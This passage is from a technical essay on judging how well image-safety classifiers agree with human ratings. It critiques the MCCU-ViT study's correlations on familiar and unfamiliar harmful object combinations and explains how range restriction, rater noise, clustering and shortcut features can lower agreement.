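Here n_k is the number of items with median k, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The measure would detect a classifier that avoids the ends of the scale. It can miss errors on single images, since swapping the scores of two images with the same median doesn't change its value, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to correlation.

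Correcting for noise doesn't help if the panel reliably measures something other than what was intended. Narayanan compared one language model's ratings of the 1,600 summaries with those of two panels, three experts and five crowdworkers. The average correlation was 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Both panels' average ratings were reliable enough that correcting for noise would not have removed the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the model's did.

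Narayanan found that the experts' ratings depended partly on which system had written a summary, while the crowdworkers' depended mostly on the article. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated twice and saw each other's first scores before the second round, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of procedure. It also used only one collection of texts, and panels rating images may differ less. Still, researchers can check whether the correlation depends on who was asked by having a second panel rate even part of the test images.

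## A worked case: one classifier, 0.83 on familiar images and 0.49 on unfamiliar ones

Zhang and colleagues tested MCCU-ViT this way. They built the classifier to count images in which two harmless things together take on a harmful meaning. Its output had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with human ratings on 500 familiar images and 0.49 on 500 unfamiliar ones. They concluded that the classifier can replace human annotators and generalises to new combinations. The first conclusion depends on information they don't report, and the evidence for the second is weaker than they suggest.

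### How MCCU-ViT works

Zhang and colleagues trained three small classification heads on embeddings from a frozen CLIP encoder. One head identifies the first object in the picture, another identifies the second, and the third assigns the whole picture to a safety category. They trained all three on TwoHamsters, a dataset they built around 51 pairs of individually harmless things. Training ran for 15 passes through the data, and they kept the version that did best on a separate validation set.

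The safety head was correct about 80% of the time, and the object heads were correct more than 98% of the time. An earlier version of the paper describes a rule that uses this difference. If both object heads are confident, the classifier bases its verdict on whether the pair is in the dataset's list of harmful combinations. This rule raised accuracy above 99%.

Suppose the list included a swimmer with a red warning flag. If a picture showed both, the object heads would detect them, and the lookup would return "unsafe" even if the safety head classified the picture as safe. A picture of a skater beside a thin-ice sign shows a similar danger, but if neither object was in the training data, the object heads would probably have low confidence, and the result would presumably depend on the safety head. The lookup is a sensible way to count known combinations, but it can't help with new ones,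 so the 99% is weak evidence of how the classifier will do on them.

A later version of the paper says only that the classifier combines the outputs of the three heads, so the rule may have changed.

### The familiar and unfamiliar images

To build TwoHamsters, Zhang and colleagues took prompts for each pair of objects from existing datasets and had a language model write more. They blocked explicitly violent or criminal words so that any harm would come from the combination of objects. The language model also wrote prompts for each object alone. They then generated pictures from the prompts and kept a pair's prompt only if its picture showed both objects about as clearly as the single-object pictures did.

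Two reviewers independently checked every remaining sample, and a committee settled their disagreements. This review removed about 5% of the samples as borderline. That makes the training data cleaner, but it also removes some of the images on which a classifier and a person would be most likely to disagree.

The unfamiliar images come from HarmfulCmb, which another team built for research on stopping an image generator from producing certain combinations of objects while keeping its ability to draw each object separately (Nie, Yao and colleagues, 2025, *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*). The team chose ten harmful themes, had GPT-4 write prompts for them, and ran the prompts through Stable Diffusion. They checked by hand that the pictures fitted the theme and continued until they had 100 prompts per theme. Five themes concern minors doing things that are illegal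 or dangerous at their age, such as drinking alcohol, and another is drink-driving.

HarmfulCmb is a set of prompts, so the 500 images had to be generated from them. Zhang and colleagues describe the rating study without naming the generator or explaining how they chose the images. If the generator was also new to the classifier, the unfamiliar images differed from the familiar ones in their generator as well as their combinations.

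Zhang and colleagues call the combinations in HarmfulCmb "completely unseen" by MCCU-ViT. This is doubtful, because at least three of the ten themes have close counterparts among the 51 training pairs. One theme has the same two elements as a training pair, and the themes of under-age drinking and drink-driving involve much the same objects as two other training pairs. Zhang and colleagues may have left these themes out, but they don't say so.

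The overlap could raise the overall correlation considerably. Suppose the 500 images were spread evenly over the ten themes, the classifier did as well on the three overlapping themes as on TwoHamsters (0.83), and the scores and ratings had the same averages and spreads in every theme. The correlation on the other seven themes would then be about 0.34, compared with 0.49 overall.

### The two correlations

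Three experts independently rated the images from 1 (safe) to 5 (unsafe). Zhang and colleagues used the "consensus score" as the human reference.

| Images | Number | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoHamsters (familiar) | 500 | 0.8322 | 0.7751 |
| HarmfulCmb (unfamiliar) | 500 | 0.4904 | 0.5267 |

Pearson's r falls by 0.34 and Spearman's rho by 0.25, so an operator who only needs the images in the right order would lose somewhat less than the drop in r implies.

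The figures in the next table are not in the paper but follow from its correlations and sample sizes.

| Calculated figure | TwoHamsters | HarmfulCmb |
|---|---|---|
| Shared variance (r squared) | 69% | 24% |
| 95% interval for r, if images are independent | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| 95% interval for r, if images come in groups | 0.77 to 0.88 | 0.17 to 0.72 |
| Pairs of images in the same order as the raters | about 80% | about 67% |

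Shared variance is the proportion of variation in human ratings that a straight-line fit to the classifier's output explains. On the unfamiliar images, the line leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained, though some of that is noise in the ratings. The last row is a rough conversion that assumes bell-shaped distributions of scores and ratings. Random guessing would order 50% of the pairs correctly.

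The images come in groups, and HarmfulCmb has only ten themes, so treating each image as independent overstates the evidence. With 50 images per theme and the within-group correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the unfamiliar images provide about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the familiar images about as much as 137. The gap between the two Pearson correlations is then about 3.2 standard errors on Fisher's scale, compared with more than ten if the images were independent. A gap of that size would still be hard to explain by chance, but the unfamiliar correlation itself is very uncertain and could easily have been 0.3 or 0.6 with ten different themes.

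Zhang and colleagues stress that the correlation of 0.49 is statistically significant. With 500 independent images, any correlation above about 0.09 would be.

The p-values can also be used to check how many images went into each correlation. The two for HarmfulCmb match 500 images. For TwoHamsters, a Pearson correlation of 0.8322 on 500 images should have a p-value of about 10⁻¹²⁹, but the paper gives 2.33 × 10⁻¹¹⁸, which fits about 456 images. The p-value for Spearman's rho fits about 459. About 40 familiar images may therefore be missing from the calculation. Losing them at random would hardly matter, but if the classifier couldn't score them, the 0.83 is probably too high.

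### Two other classifiers on unseen pairs

Zhang and colleagues also retrained two existing classifiers on TwoHamsters: MultiHeaded, which uses CLIP, and PerspectiveVision, a vision-language model adapted for safety. They tested each on a random split and on a pair-disjoint split, which holds out whole pairs.

| Classifier | Recall, random split | Recall, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 90.56% | 68.26% |
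| PerspectiveVision | 84.87% | 69.89% |

MultiHeaded missed 9% of harmful images on the random split and 32% on unseen pairs, while PerspectiveVision missed 15% and 30%, respectively. A developer who compared them only on the random split would have expected MultiHeaded to catch more harmful images, but on unseen pairs their recall was about equal.

This comparison isolates the effect of new combinations better than the one with HarmfulCmb, because all the images come from the same dataset. It is also relevant to MCCU-ViT, because Zhang and colleagues describe that model as a slightly modified MultiHeaded. The test may be a little too easy, since some objects occur in several of the 51 pairs and a classifier may already have been trained on one or both objects in an unseen pair.

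Retraining did help with unseen pairs. The two classifiers had caught only about a fifth of the harmful images in the TwoHamsters test set before retraining. The training must therefore have taught them something beyond the particular pairs, but it may only have taught them to flag more images. Recall doesn't measure how often the retrained classifiers flagged harmless pictures of the same objects.

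*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) found a similar pattern for harm that arises from an image and its text together. Detectors trained on labels improved on material like their training data but transferred poorly to other kinds of harm. The study's dataset includes 971 harmless samples, which its developers made by replacing the harmful text on an image with a positive phrase. These samples can show whether a detector responds to the combination of image and text or only to the image.

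### How Zhang and colleagues read the results

The earlier version of the paper uses the correlations to test whether MCCU-ViT has merely memorised which objects occur together, and calls the results "compelling evidence against overfitting". The later version uses the same correlations to test whether the classifier can replace human annotators in large evaluations, and concludes that it can. Both versions say that the correlation of 0.49 shows that MCCU-ViT has learned transferable patterns of risk.

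The strongest support for their reading that some of the learning transfers is that the correlation on unfamiliar images is well above zero. If the classifier had only memorised the 51 pairs and HarmfulCmb contained none of them, we would have little reason to expect its output to rise with the ratings. The results for MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision also fit this reading.

But a classifier can get a moderate correlation without recognizing harmful combinations. HarmfulCmb includes some themes with weapons and others with alcohol and tobacco. If people rate the weapon images as less safe, the scores of a classifier that responds only to weapons would correlate somewhat with their ratings. The overlap with the training pairs could also explain part of the correlation.

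For each unfamiliar theme, a better test would include pictures of each object alone and of the objects together in a harmless arrangement. For the skater and the thin-ice sign, one picture might show the skater on a rink while the sign leans against a wall. A classifier that had learned how objects combine should give that picture a lower risk score than a picture of the skater on a frozen lake beside the sign.

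Zhang and colleagues are more cautious elsewhere. Their abstract lists retraining detectors among the defences that fail against unseen combinations, although the retrained detectors still caught nearly 70% of the harmful images. They also give a good reason for not offering MCCU-ViT as a general filter. Whether two harmless things are offensive together depends on culture and can change, so no fixed list of offensive combinations stays complete.

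### What the paper leaves out

The claim that MCCU-ViT can replace annotators depends on how well the three raters agreed with each other, which Zhang and colleagues don't report for these ratings. A fair standard would be how closely a fourth person's ratings would match the average of the three. If a single rating has reliability ρ₁ and the average of three has reliability ρ₃, the expected correlation is

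$$r_{\text{fourth rater}} = \sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_3}$$

On the familiar images, MCCU-ViT's 0.83 matches what a fourth rater would achieve if a single rating had a reliability of about 0.76. If the raters were less consistent than that, the classifier agreed with them better than another person would have, and if they were more consistent, it did worse. Either is possible, since Palaskar and colleagues' trained annotators reached an alpha of 0.806 on a different task. On the unfamiliar images, the classifier would match a fourth rater only if a single rating had a reliability of about 0.37, which would be low for experts using the same scale.

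The formula also assumes that the consensus score is an average of independent ratings. The three raters worked independently, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they combined the ratings into one score, and that step may have involved discussion.

It is also unclear which output Zhang and colleagues compared with the ratings. MCCU-ViT has two heads that name objects and one that chooses a category, and none directly gives a severity from 1 to 5. They may have used the safety head's probability, the confidence of the object heads, or the final verdict.

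If they used the verdict, the correlation of 0.83 would not be evidence of graded judgement. Suppose half the familiar images show a single object, with an average rating of 1.5, and half show a harmful pair, with an average rating of 4.0. If the standard deviation within each half is 0.8, a classifier that correctly labels every image as safe or unsafe, but does not distinguish a mildly offensive picture from a very harmful one, has a Pearson correlation of 0.84 with the ratings.

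Zhang and colleagues also don't report the spread of the ratings, or how many of the familiar images, if any, were harmless single-object pictures. HarmfulCmb's prompts are all meant to produce harmful images, so its ratings may have been bunched near the unsafe end, and that alone would lower the correlation.

Zhang and colleagues also don't say whether they held the 500 familiar images out of training. They had enough held-out images to do so, since the recall figures in the earlier version fit a test set of exactly 1,169 harmful images, of which MCCU-ViT missed six. But they describe the 500 images only as "in-distribution". If they drew them from the whole dataset, they would have used about four-fifths of them for training or validation, and the correlation of 0.83 would partly measure memorization.

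Even if the images were held out, the training and test sets probably still shared pairs. All ten of the paper's harm categories appear in the test set, and MCCU-ViT's recall is far higher than MultiHeaded's on unseen pairs. The familiar result therefore most likely concerns new pictures of known pairs. That covers the benchmark's main use, counting the same 51 pairs in the output of different generators.

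### Who the raters were

The paper describes the three raters as experts. Its ethics appendix states that the study involved no outside participants and that the authors did all the manual annotation. The raters were therefore almost certainly authors, and they may also have reviewed the classifier's training labels.

Zhang and colleagues had a good reason for this arrangement, which spared other people from seeing disturbing images. They also limited how long each annotator worked per day. But if the same people approve the training labels and later rate the test images, the classifier can learn their particular standard, and its agreement with that standard then raises the correlation.

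The authors also knew what each pair was supposed to mean. Someone who has spent months on a list of harmful combinations will recognise one immediately, while another viewer may see two ordinary objects. This could easily happen with TwoHamsters, because the harm often depends on a stereotype or cultural association. A panel from the general public might give some of the images much lower ratings, and the classifier could agree less with that panel, even on familiar pairs.

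For HarmfulCmb, the raters judged combinations that another team had chosen, so any advantage from a shared standard would be smaller. The 0.83 on familiar images may therefore be too high, which would explain part of the drop to 0.49. Zhang and colleagues could check this by having people who had no part in building TwoHamsters rate both sets.

On this evidence, MCCU-ViT's output follows the judgement of three people close to the project on images of 51 known pairs, but less closely on images from another team's list. The study doesn't establish whether the classifier could replace an independent panel, or how well it would perform on combinations with no counterpart in its training data.

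Zhang and colleagues could settle several of these questions by publishing a file that lists, for each image, the three ratings, the classifier's output, the prompt, the generator and whether the image was used in training. They said they would release TwoHamsters and MCCU-ViT to researchers with a verified affiliation. In mid-June 2026, the first author's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, listed a model repository named TwoHamsters but no public dataset.

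## Telling a real loss of agreement from an effect of the sample

A correlation depends on the images and the raters as well as the classifier. MCCU-ViT's drop from 0.83 to 0.49 may therefore come partly or wholly from differences between the two samples. A crude classifier could also look good with a correlation of 0.83.

### A narrower range of ratings

*Development and validation of an integrated wearable system for continuous cardiorespiratory monitoring* compared a wearable sensor with a reference device in healthy young adults. After exercise, the reference readings of blood oxygen all lay between 96% and 99%, and the correlation between the two devices was low. Changing one of the twenty readings by a few points would have shifted the correlation noticeably. The paper attributes the low correlation to the narrow range. That range makes the low correlation weak evidence against the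 sensor, but it isn't evidence that the sensor works. Judging that requires looking at the size of the errors. The statisticians Bland and Altman, quoted in *A ratiometric-based measure of gene co-expression*, made the general point that a correlation depends on the population as well as on the variables.

An unfamiliar set can have a narrow range of ratings if, for example, every image in it is meant to be unsafe. Suppose the risk score follows the panel mean along a straight line, apart from a random error that is equally large everywhere. Let u be the standard deviation of the panel means on the unfamiliar images, divided by their standard deviation on the familiar ones. If the familiar correlation is r, a classifier that is just as good on the unfamiliar images should have a correlation there of

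$$r_u = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2(u^2 - 1)}}$$

A correlation of 0.83 would fall to about 0.60 if the spread were halved, and to about 0.51 if the spread were 40% of the original. It would fall to 0.49 if the spread were about 38% of the original.

For example, suppose the familiar panel means have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the unfamiliar ones are spread evenly between about 3.2 and 5, with a standard deviation of 0.53. If the classifier's converted scores differ from the panel means by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.94 points, the correlation is 0.83 on the familiar images and 0.49 on the unfamiliar ones. The mean absolute error is about 0.75 points on both. Comparing the spreads and the absolute errors would therefore show that the classifier had not become worse.

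The researcher can also replace u with 1/u in the formula to estimate what the correlation would be on a wider range. *The academic wanderer* (2021) uses two such corrections, Thorndike's Case 2 and Case 3. Case 2, which is the formula above, applies when the selection is on one of the two variables being correlated. Case 3 applies when the selection is on a third variable, such as the theme of an image. Researchers usually choose unfamiliar images by theme or source and not by rating, so the Case 2 figure is only a rough guide.

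*Predictive validities* (2009) criticises how the publisher of a university admissions test reports its results. It points out that correcting a correlation for the sample's range requires a straight-line relation, independent errors and equal error variance, and that people rarely test these assumptions. It also objects that corrections which raise a correlation are much more popular than those which lower it. Equal error variance is doubtful on a five-point scale, because nobody can rate an image above 5. If errors are smaller near the unsafe end, the correlation in a set of mostly unsafe images should fall less than the formula predicts.

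Some researchers do not correct correlations for restricted range. In *Explain Your Code* (2026), two scores for students' programs correlated at 0.57 on one exercise and 0.02 on another, where most students had full marks on one of the scores. The paper notes the restricted range but does not correct for it, because that would require guessing the unrestricted distribution. A researcher with a set of familiar images has a wider distribution to refer to, but should still publish the uncorrected figure.

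Another remedy is to count only pairs of images that people clearly rated differently. Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024) do this in *Beyond Correlation: Evaluating Multimedia Quality Models with the Constrained Concordance Index*. They count a pair only if the 95% confidence intervals of its two mean ratings don't overlap, and report the share of these pairs that a model orders correctly. They tested this measure on models that predict the quality of speech recordings and compressed images. Within the top or bottom quarter of the ratings, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations all fell well below their full-data values, while the new measure changed little.

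The method needs a fairly large panel. If individual ratings of an image have a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval extends about 0.33 points either side of the mean with 25 raters, but about 2 points with three. With three raters, two images would have to be about 4 points apart, the whole length of the scale, for their intervals not to overlap.

### Noisier ratings

Raters may also agree less with each other about the unfamiliar images. If the classifier follows the true averages equally well on both sets, the correlation changes with the square root of the panel's reliability:

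$$r_2 = r_1\sqrt{\frac{\rho_2}{\rho_1}}$$

If reliability fell from 0.9 to 0.5, a correlation of 0.83 would fall to about 0.62. For the correlation to fall to 0.49, reliability would have to drop to about 0.31. With three raters, the reliability of a single rating would then have to drop from 0.75 to 0.13. The DIVE raters reached 0.24, even on images chosen because people had disagreed about them.

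To find out how much noise there is, the researcher can estimate the highest correlation that a perfect classifier could expect on each set. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, gives a formula that allows the number of raters and the amount of disagreement to vary from image to image:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{V - \overline{s^2/m}}{V}}$$

Here V is the variance of the panel means across images, s² is the variance of one image's ratings, m is the number of raters per image, and the bar means an average over all images. If V is 1.0, the average s² is 0.6 and each image has three raters, the ceiling is 0.89. If V is 0.4 instead, the ceiling falls to 0.71, even though the raters disagree just as much. Cumlin recommends at least 50 images with three ratings each.

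A narrow range therefore lowers the correlation through both the classifier's errors and the raters' noise. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (Pieper and Voran, 2026) derives the same ceiling, which depends on both the spread of the true averages and the number of raters. Suppose the classifier is exactly as good on the unfamiliar images as on the familiar ones, where the reliability is 0.9. Suppose also that the true averages of the unfamiliar images have half the spread, with the same noise. The panel means would then have 0.57 times the spread they had on the familiar images, because the noise hasn't shrunk. The range formula would predict a correlation of 0.65, but the actual figure would be 0.56, because the reliability would have fallen to 0.69. If the variance of the noise also doubled, the correlation would be 0.49.

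Cumlin applied the ceiling to DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts how people rate the quality of speech recordings. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.873 over all 2,500 recordings, where the ceiling was 0.954. On recordings with bursts of distortion it was 0.392, where the ceiling was 0.701. If the drop came only from noise lowering the ceiling, the second correlation should have been about 0.64, so noise accounts for roughly half the drop. The rest may be because the model is worse at judging these recordings, but a narrower range of quality could also explain part of it.

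Correcting a correlation for noise can give badly wrong results when reliability is low. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) correlated two measures of the difficulty of training images within each of 100 classes of about 500 images. The textbook correction, which divides by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, gave impossible correlations, above 1 in absolute value, in 70 classes. Li and Ni recommend correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and using the upper ends of their confidence intervals in the correction. If a classifier always gives the same image the same score, the correction needs only the panel's reliability.

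The researcher should also combine the ratings the same way on both sets. *SANEval* (2026) compared automated scores for 500 generated images with the average of four human ratings. Rounding those averages to whole numbers raised the overall correlation from 0.10 to 0.22.

Two panels can have similar reliabilities without judging the same thing, as the experts and crowdworkers in Narayanan's study showed. If different people rated the familiar and unfamiliar images, both panels should rate some of the same images so the researcher can check whether they share a standard.

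### Two clumps of images

Suppose half the familiar images are plainly safe and half plainly unsafe. The panel means average 1.5 in the safe half and 4.5 in the unsafe half, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each. The risk scores average 0.15 and 0.85, with a standard deviation of 0.15 within each. Within each half, the scores are unrelated to the ratings.

Each half's average rating is 1.5 points from the overall average, so the variance of the ratings is 1.5² + 0.6² = 2.61. The variance of the scores is 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.145, and the covariance is 1.5 × 0.35 = 0.525. The correlation is then

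$$r = \frac{0.525}{\sqrt{2.61 \times 0.145}} \approx 0.85$$

An operator could use this classifier to separate the two halves, but not to pick out the worst or mildest unsafe images.

Tu, Li and Shepherd (2024), in *Between- and Within-Cluster Spearman Rank Correlations*, set out the general rule. Let I with subscript x be the share of the variance in ratings that lies between groups, and I with subscript y the same share for the scores. If the spreads and the correlation within groups are the same in every group, then

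$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{between}}\sqrt{I_x I_y} + r_{\text{within}}\sqrt{(1-I_x)(1-I_y)}$$

In the example, the two shares are 0.86 and 0.84, so the total correlation is 0.85 plus 0.15 times the correlation within the halves. The total would be 1.00 if a classifier ordered the images within each half perfectly, and it would still be 0.85 if the classifier ordered them at random.

Researchers should report the correlation within each half and within each category of harm. Each part has a narrower range than the full set, which by itself lowers the correlation, so they should compare the result with what the range formula predicts. In the example, each half has 0.37 of the full spread, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.52. The actual correlation is zero, so the classifier has only sorted the images into two groups.

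*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) similarly checked an automated judge of emotional-support conversations. The judge's scores had an overall Spearman correlation of 0.40 with people's ratings, but it ranked conversations better in the upper half of its score range than in the lower half. The paper advises against relying on the judge to rank two models that both score low. This pattern is uncertain because there were only 64 conversations across several score bands.

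Pooling groups can also hide good agreement. In one of Tu and colleagues' toy examples, the correlations within and between groups are strong but run in opposite directions, so the total correlation is zero. Similarly, a classifier might rank images well within each theme but score every image of alcohol too low. If half the variance in both scores and ratings lies between themes, a correlation of 0.83 within themes and 0.15 between them gives a total correlation of 0.49.

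### What the figures for MCCU-ViT allow

Zhang and colleagues do not report the spreads, reliabilities or within-group correlations needed to tell these explanations apart, but their other figures make some more likely than others.

The ratings quite plausibly span a narrower range for the unfamiliar images. TwoHamsters has 5,851 prompts for harmful pairs and 11,702 for single harmless objects. If Zhang and colleagues drew the 500 familiar images at random from these, about two-thirds would be safe, whereas HarmfulCmb's prompts are all meant to produce harmful images. The spread of the unfamiliar ratings could then easily be 0.38 times that of the familiar ratings, which would explain the whole drop in agreement. This explanation would be much weaker if the familiar images all showed harmful pairs.

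Noise alone seems unlikely to explain the drop. Unless it arose by luck, the correlation of 0.83 on the familiar images requires a panel reliability of at least 0.69, and the maximum possible reliability is 1. For noise to explain the whole drop, reliability on the unfamiliar images would have to be between 0.24 and 0.35, which would be very low for three people who worked on the same project and used the same scale. The paper's only agreement figure, a Gwet's AC1 of 0.73, is for the experts' approval of samples for the dataset, not for these ratings.

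Some evidence also suggests a real loss of agreement. The two retrained classifiers caught fewer harmful images when the pairs were new, and a narrow range of severity ratings can't explain that, because recall doesn't depend on how the raters ordered the harmful images. MCCU-ViT probably has a similar weakness. Both a real loss and the narrower range seem to contribute to the drop, but the published figures don't show how much each contributes.

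Comparing the Pearson and Spearman correlations can hint at whether the data are clumped. If scores and ratings have bell-shaped distributions, a Pearson correlation of 0.83 goes with a Spearman correlation of about 0.82, and 0.49 with about 0.47.

| Images | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Rho expected from bell shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoHamsters | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| HarmfulCmb | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
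| Two equal clumps (the example above) | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The familiar images are distributed more like two clumps than a bell curve. If the raters and the classifier both divided them cleanly into the same two equal halves, a rho of 0.78 would mean a rank correlation of only about 0.1 within each half. If two-thirds of the images were safe and one-third unsafe, the correlation within each group would be about 0.3. With such a clean split, MCCU-ViT might rank harmful images no better on TwoHamsters than on HarmfulCmb, and the drop from 0.83 to 0.49 would be weak evidence about how it handles new combinations.

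Other patterns can also push Pearson above Spearman. Many tied ratings lower the highest possible Spearman correlation, and a few extreme images can raise Pearson. *Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (2020) found that several automated quality measures had high Pearson but weaker Spearman correlations. It attributes this to low-quality images dominating the Pearson figure while the measures failed to rank the high-quality ones. On HarmfulCmb, where Spearman is higher, the relation may be curved, or a few badly misjudged images may lower Pearson. Differences of 0.04 or 0.05 could also be partly chance, especially with only ten themes.

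A scatter plot would show whether the points form clumps. The standard deviations of the two sets of ratings would show how much of the drop in agreement the range of ratings can explain, and the three individual ratings of each image would show how much noise can explain.

### The checks in order

A researcher who finds a lower correlation on unfamiliar images can work through these checks, starting with the cheapest:

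1. Plot the risk scores against the panel means, separately for each set, with a different colour for each category. Clumps, curves and isolated points are usually easy to see, and they determine whether the formulas above apply.
2. Compare the standard deviations of the panel means and put their ratio into the range formula. If it predicts roughly the correlation observed, there is no need to assume that the classifier got worse, although it still may have.
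3. Compare the panel's reliability on the two sets, with confidence intervals. If both are clearly above zero, divide each correlation by its ceiling and see how much of the gap remains.
4. Correlate within groups: the safe and unsafe halves, each category of harm and each theme. Report the number of images in each, since a correlation on 20 images could be almost anything.
5. Compare the absolute errors, using the same conversion to the five-point scale for both sets. Noise in the panel means adds to these errors too. In squared errors it adds s²/m on average, which the researcher can subtract. If the mean squared error is 0.9 on the familiar images and 1.1 on the unfamiliar ones, and noise accounts for 0.1 and 0.3 of these, the classifier's own error is 0.8 on both.
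6. Look at the images with the largest disagreements, perhaps the top twenty in each set, and have new raters judge them without seeing the scores or the earlier ratings. Some will be images that the first panel happened to rate oddly, and the new ratings will be closer to the classifier's scores. If the others share a theme, a style or a generator, that is the place to look for a real weakness.

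## Why classifiers lose agreement on unfamiliar images

If agreement on the unfamiliar images is still low after these checks, the classifier probably does rate them less accurately. The researcher then needs to find out why, because the fix depends on the cause. For example, better training images can stop a classifier from relying on a shortcut, but they help little if its encoder doesn't capture what makes an image harmful.

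### Shortcuts in the training images

Training adjusts a classifier until its outputs match the labels on the training images. This rewards any feature that separates safe images from unsafe ones, whether or not human raters use it. A shortcut is a feature that separates the training images correctly but has little to do with the harm.

Suppose half of a set of photographs are unsafe because they show an injury, and a classifier can use two features. One is whether an image appears to show an injury, and the other is whether it contains a lot of red. Each feature matches the human label on 90% of the photographs, and their errors are independent. Red is predictive because injuries in photographs are often bloody. In the unfamiliar set, which consists of paintings and black-and-white photographs, the injury feature still matches on 90% of the images, but red matches on only 50%, which is no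 better than guessing.

| What the classifier's score uses | Correlation with labels, familiar | Correlation with labels, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Injury only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Red only | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| The average of the two | 0.88 | 0.57 |

The first two classifiers tie on the familiar images, so a researcher couldn't tell which one works on paintings by comparing their correlations on more photographs from the same source. Researchers call this problem underspecification. Several classifiers fit the training data equally well, and something incidental, such as the random numbers that training starts from, can determine which one training produces. The classifier that averages the two features is more worrying. It agrees best with people on the familiar images, so a researcher would choose it, but its correlation falls to 0.57 on the unfamiliar ones. Its training also worked correctly.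 A least-squares fit to the photographs gives the two features equal weight because red is evidence of injury in photographs.

Qu and colleagues found a similar near-tie when they trained their own classifiers. They trained on 80% of the UnsafeBench images and tested on the other 20% and on five outside collections. One classifier was a linear probe, which adds a single trained layer per harm category to frozen CLIP. Another also kept CLIP frozen but learned short prompts, as Q16 does. PerspectiveVision is a fine-tuned version of LLaVA, an open vision-language model. They also tested GPT-4V without training it.

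| Classifier | F1 on held-out UnsafeBench images | Average F1 on five outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on CLIP | 0.859 | 0.752 |
| PerspectiveVision | 0.844 | 0.836 |
| GPT-4V | 0.717 | 0.830 |
| Learned prompts on CLIP | 0.687 | 0.802 |

The linear probe and PerspectiveVision differed by 0.015 on the familiar images but by 0.084 on the outside collections. A developer who chose the classifier that did best on the familiar images would have picked the one that did worst on the outside collections.

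The two CLIP classifiers are a more informative pair to compare because they share an encoder. The learned prompts did much worse than the linear probe on the familiar images, but better on four of the five outside collections. The linear probe may have relied on features peculiar to UnsafeBench. The learned prompts may also flag more images, which raises F1 on any collection where most images are unsafe. Separate recall and false-alarm rates for each collection would settle this.

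### What the encoder leaves out

A classification head on a frozen encoder receives only the embedding. If the encoder gives two pictures the same embedding, the head must give them the same score, and training the head further can't change that.

The head can also fail when the embedding records every object in the picture but not how the objects relate. Suppose an encoder simply adds up one vector per object. A linear head then amounts to giving each object some points and flagging the picture if the total exceeds a threshold t. A swimmer near a red warning flag is in danger, and so is a skater near a thin-ice sign. But a swimmer in a summer lake beside last winter's thin-ice sign is safe, and so is a skater on an indoor rink decorated with red flags. If the swimmer, the flag, the skater and the ice sign are worth s, f, k and i points, a head that gets all four pictures right needs

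$$(s+f)+(k+i) > 2t \quad\text{and}\quad (s+i)+(k+f) < 2t$$

Both left-hand sides are the same sum, so no choice of points works, however many training images the developer collects. The head could learn one dangerous pair by giving both objects high scores, but this would also raise the scores of harmless pictures that contain either object. A more complex head could in effect store a list of dangerous pairs, but like MCCU-ViT's lookup, the list would not help with new pairs.

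Zhang and colleagues found signs of a similar limitation in CLIP, although CLIP is more complex. They plotted its embeddings of harmful combinations alongside those of pictures showing each object alone. The combinations tended to lie near or between the clusters for their harmless parts and did not form an unsafe cluster of their own. They were also close to CLIP's embeddings of the words for the two objects, but not necessarily to those of words for the harm. A filter that checks for resemblance to known unsafe content would therefore have little basis for flagging them.

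This evidence is limited because the plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, which could hide a direction in which the harmful combinations do differ. MultiHeaded also uses CLIP, and after retraining it still caught 68% of the harmful images of unseen pairs. CLIP embeddings therefore seem to contain some usable information about new combinations, unless the retrained classifier was just flagging more images of every kind. To measure how much, a researcher could train the same head on CLIP and on a stronger encoder, with the same pairs held out, and include harmless arrangements of the held-out objects in the test. If only the stronger encoder gave good results, the encoder would be the likely cause.

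Zhang and colleagues also mapped which parts of a picture the image generator FLUX.1 links to which words in the prompt. The maps showed the individual objects but no separate trace of the harmful relation. This helps explain why the generator draws such pictures, but it is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

### A new source or style

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to measure how much the difference between real and AI-generated images affects classifiers. They used 158 keywords covering eleven kinds of harm to search LAION-5B, a collection of web images, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Two authors labelled each of the resulting 12,932 images, and a third labelled those on which the first two disagreed. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47.

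The dataset excludes images that nobody could judge, such as very blurry ones, which leaves 5,060 real and 5,086 generated images. This removed 29% of the generated images but only 13% of the real ones, so the remaining generated images are probably easier to judge than those people find in a gallery of such images.

Eight classifiers were tested, each only on the kinds of harm it is supposed to cover. The table gives F1 scores for the sexual and violent images.

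| Classifier | Training images | Sexual, real | Sexual, generated | Violent, real | Violent, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Real | 0.783 | 0.678 | – | – |
| NudeNet | Real | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – |
| Q16 | Real | – | – | 0.693 | 0.612 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | None listed | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.247 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA | General-purpose model | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.413 | 0.632 |
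| InstructBLIP | General-purpose model | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.606 | 0.629 |
| GPT-4V | General-purpose model | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.712 |

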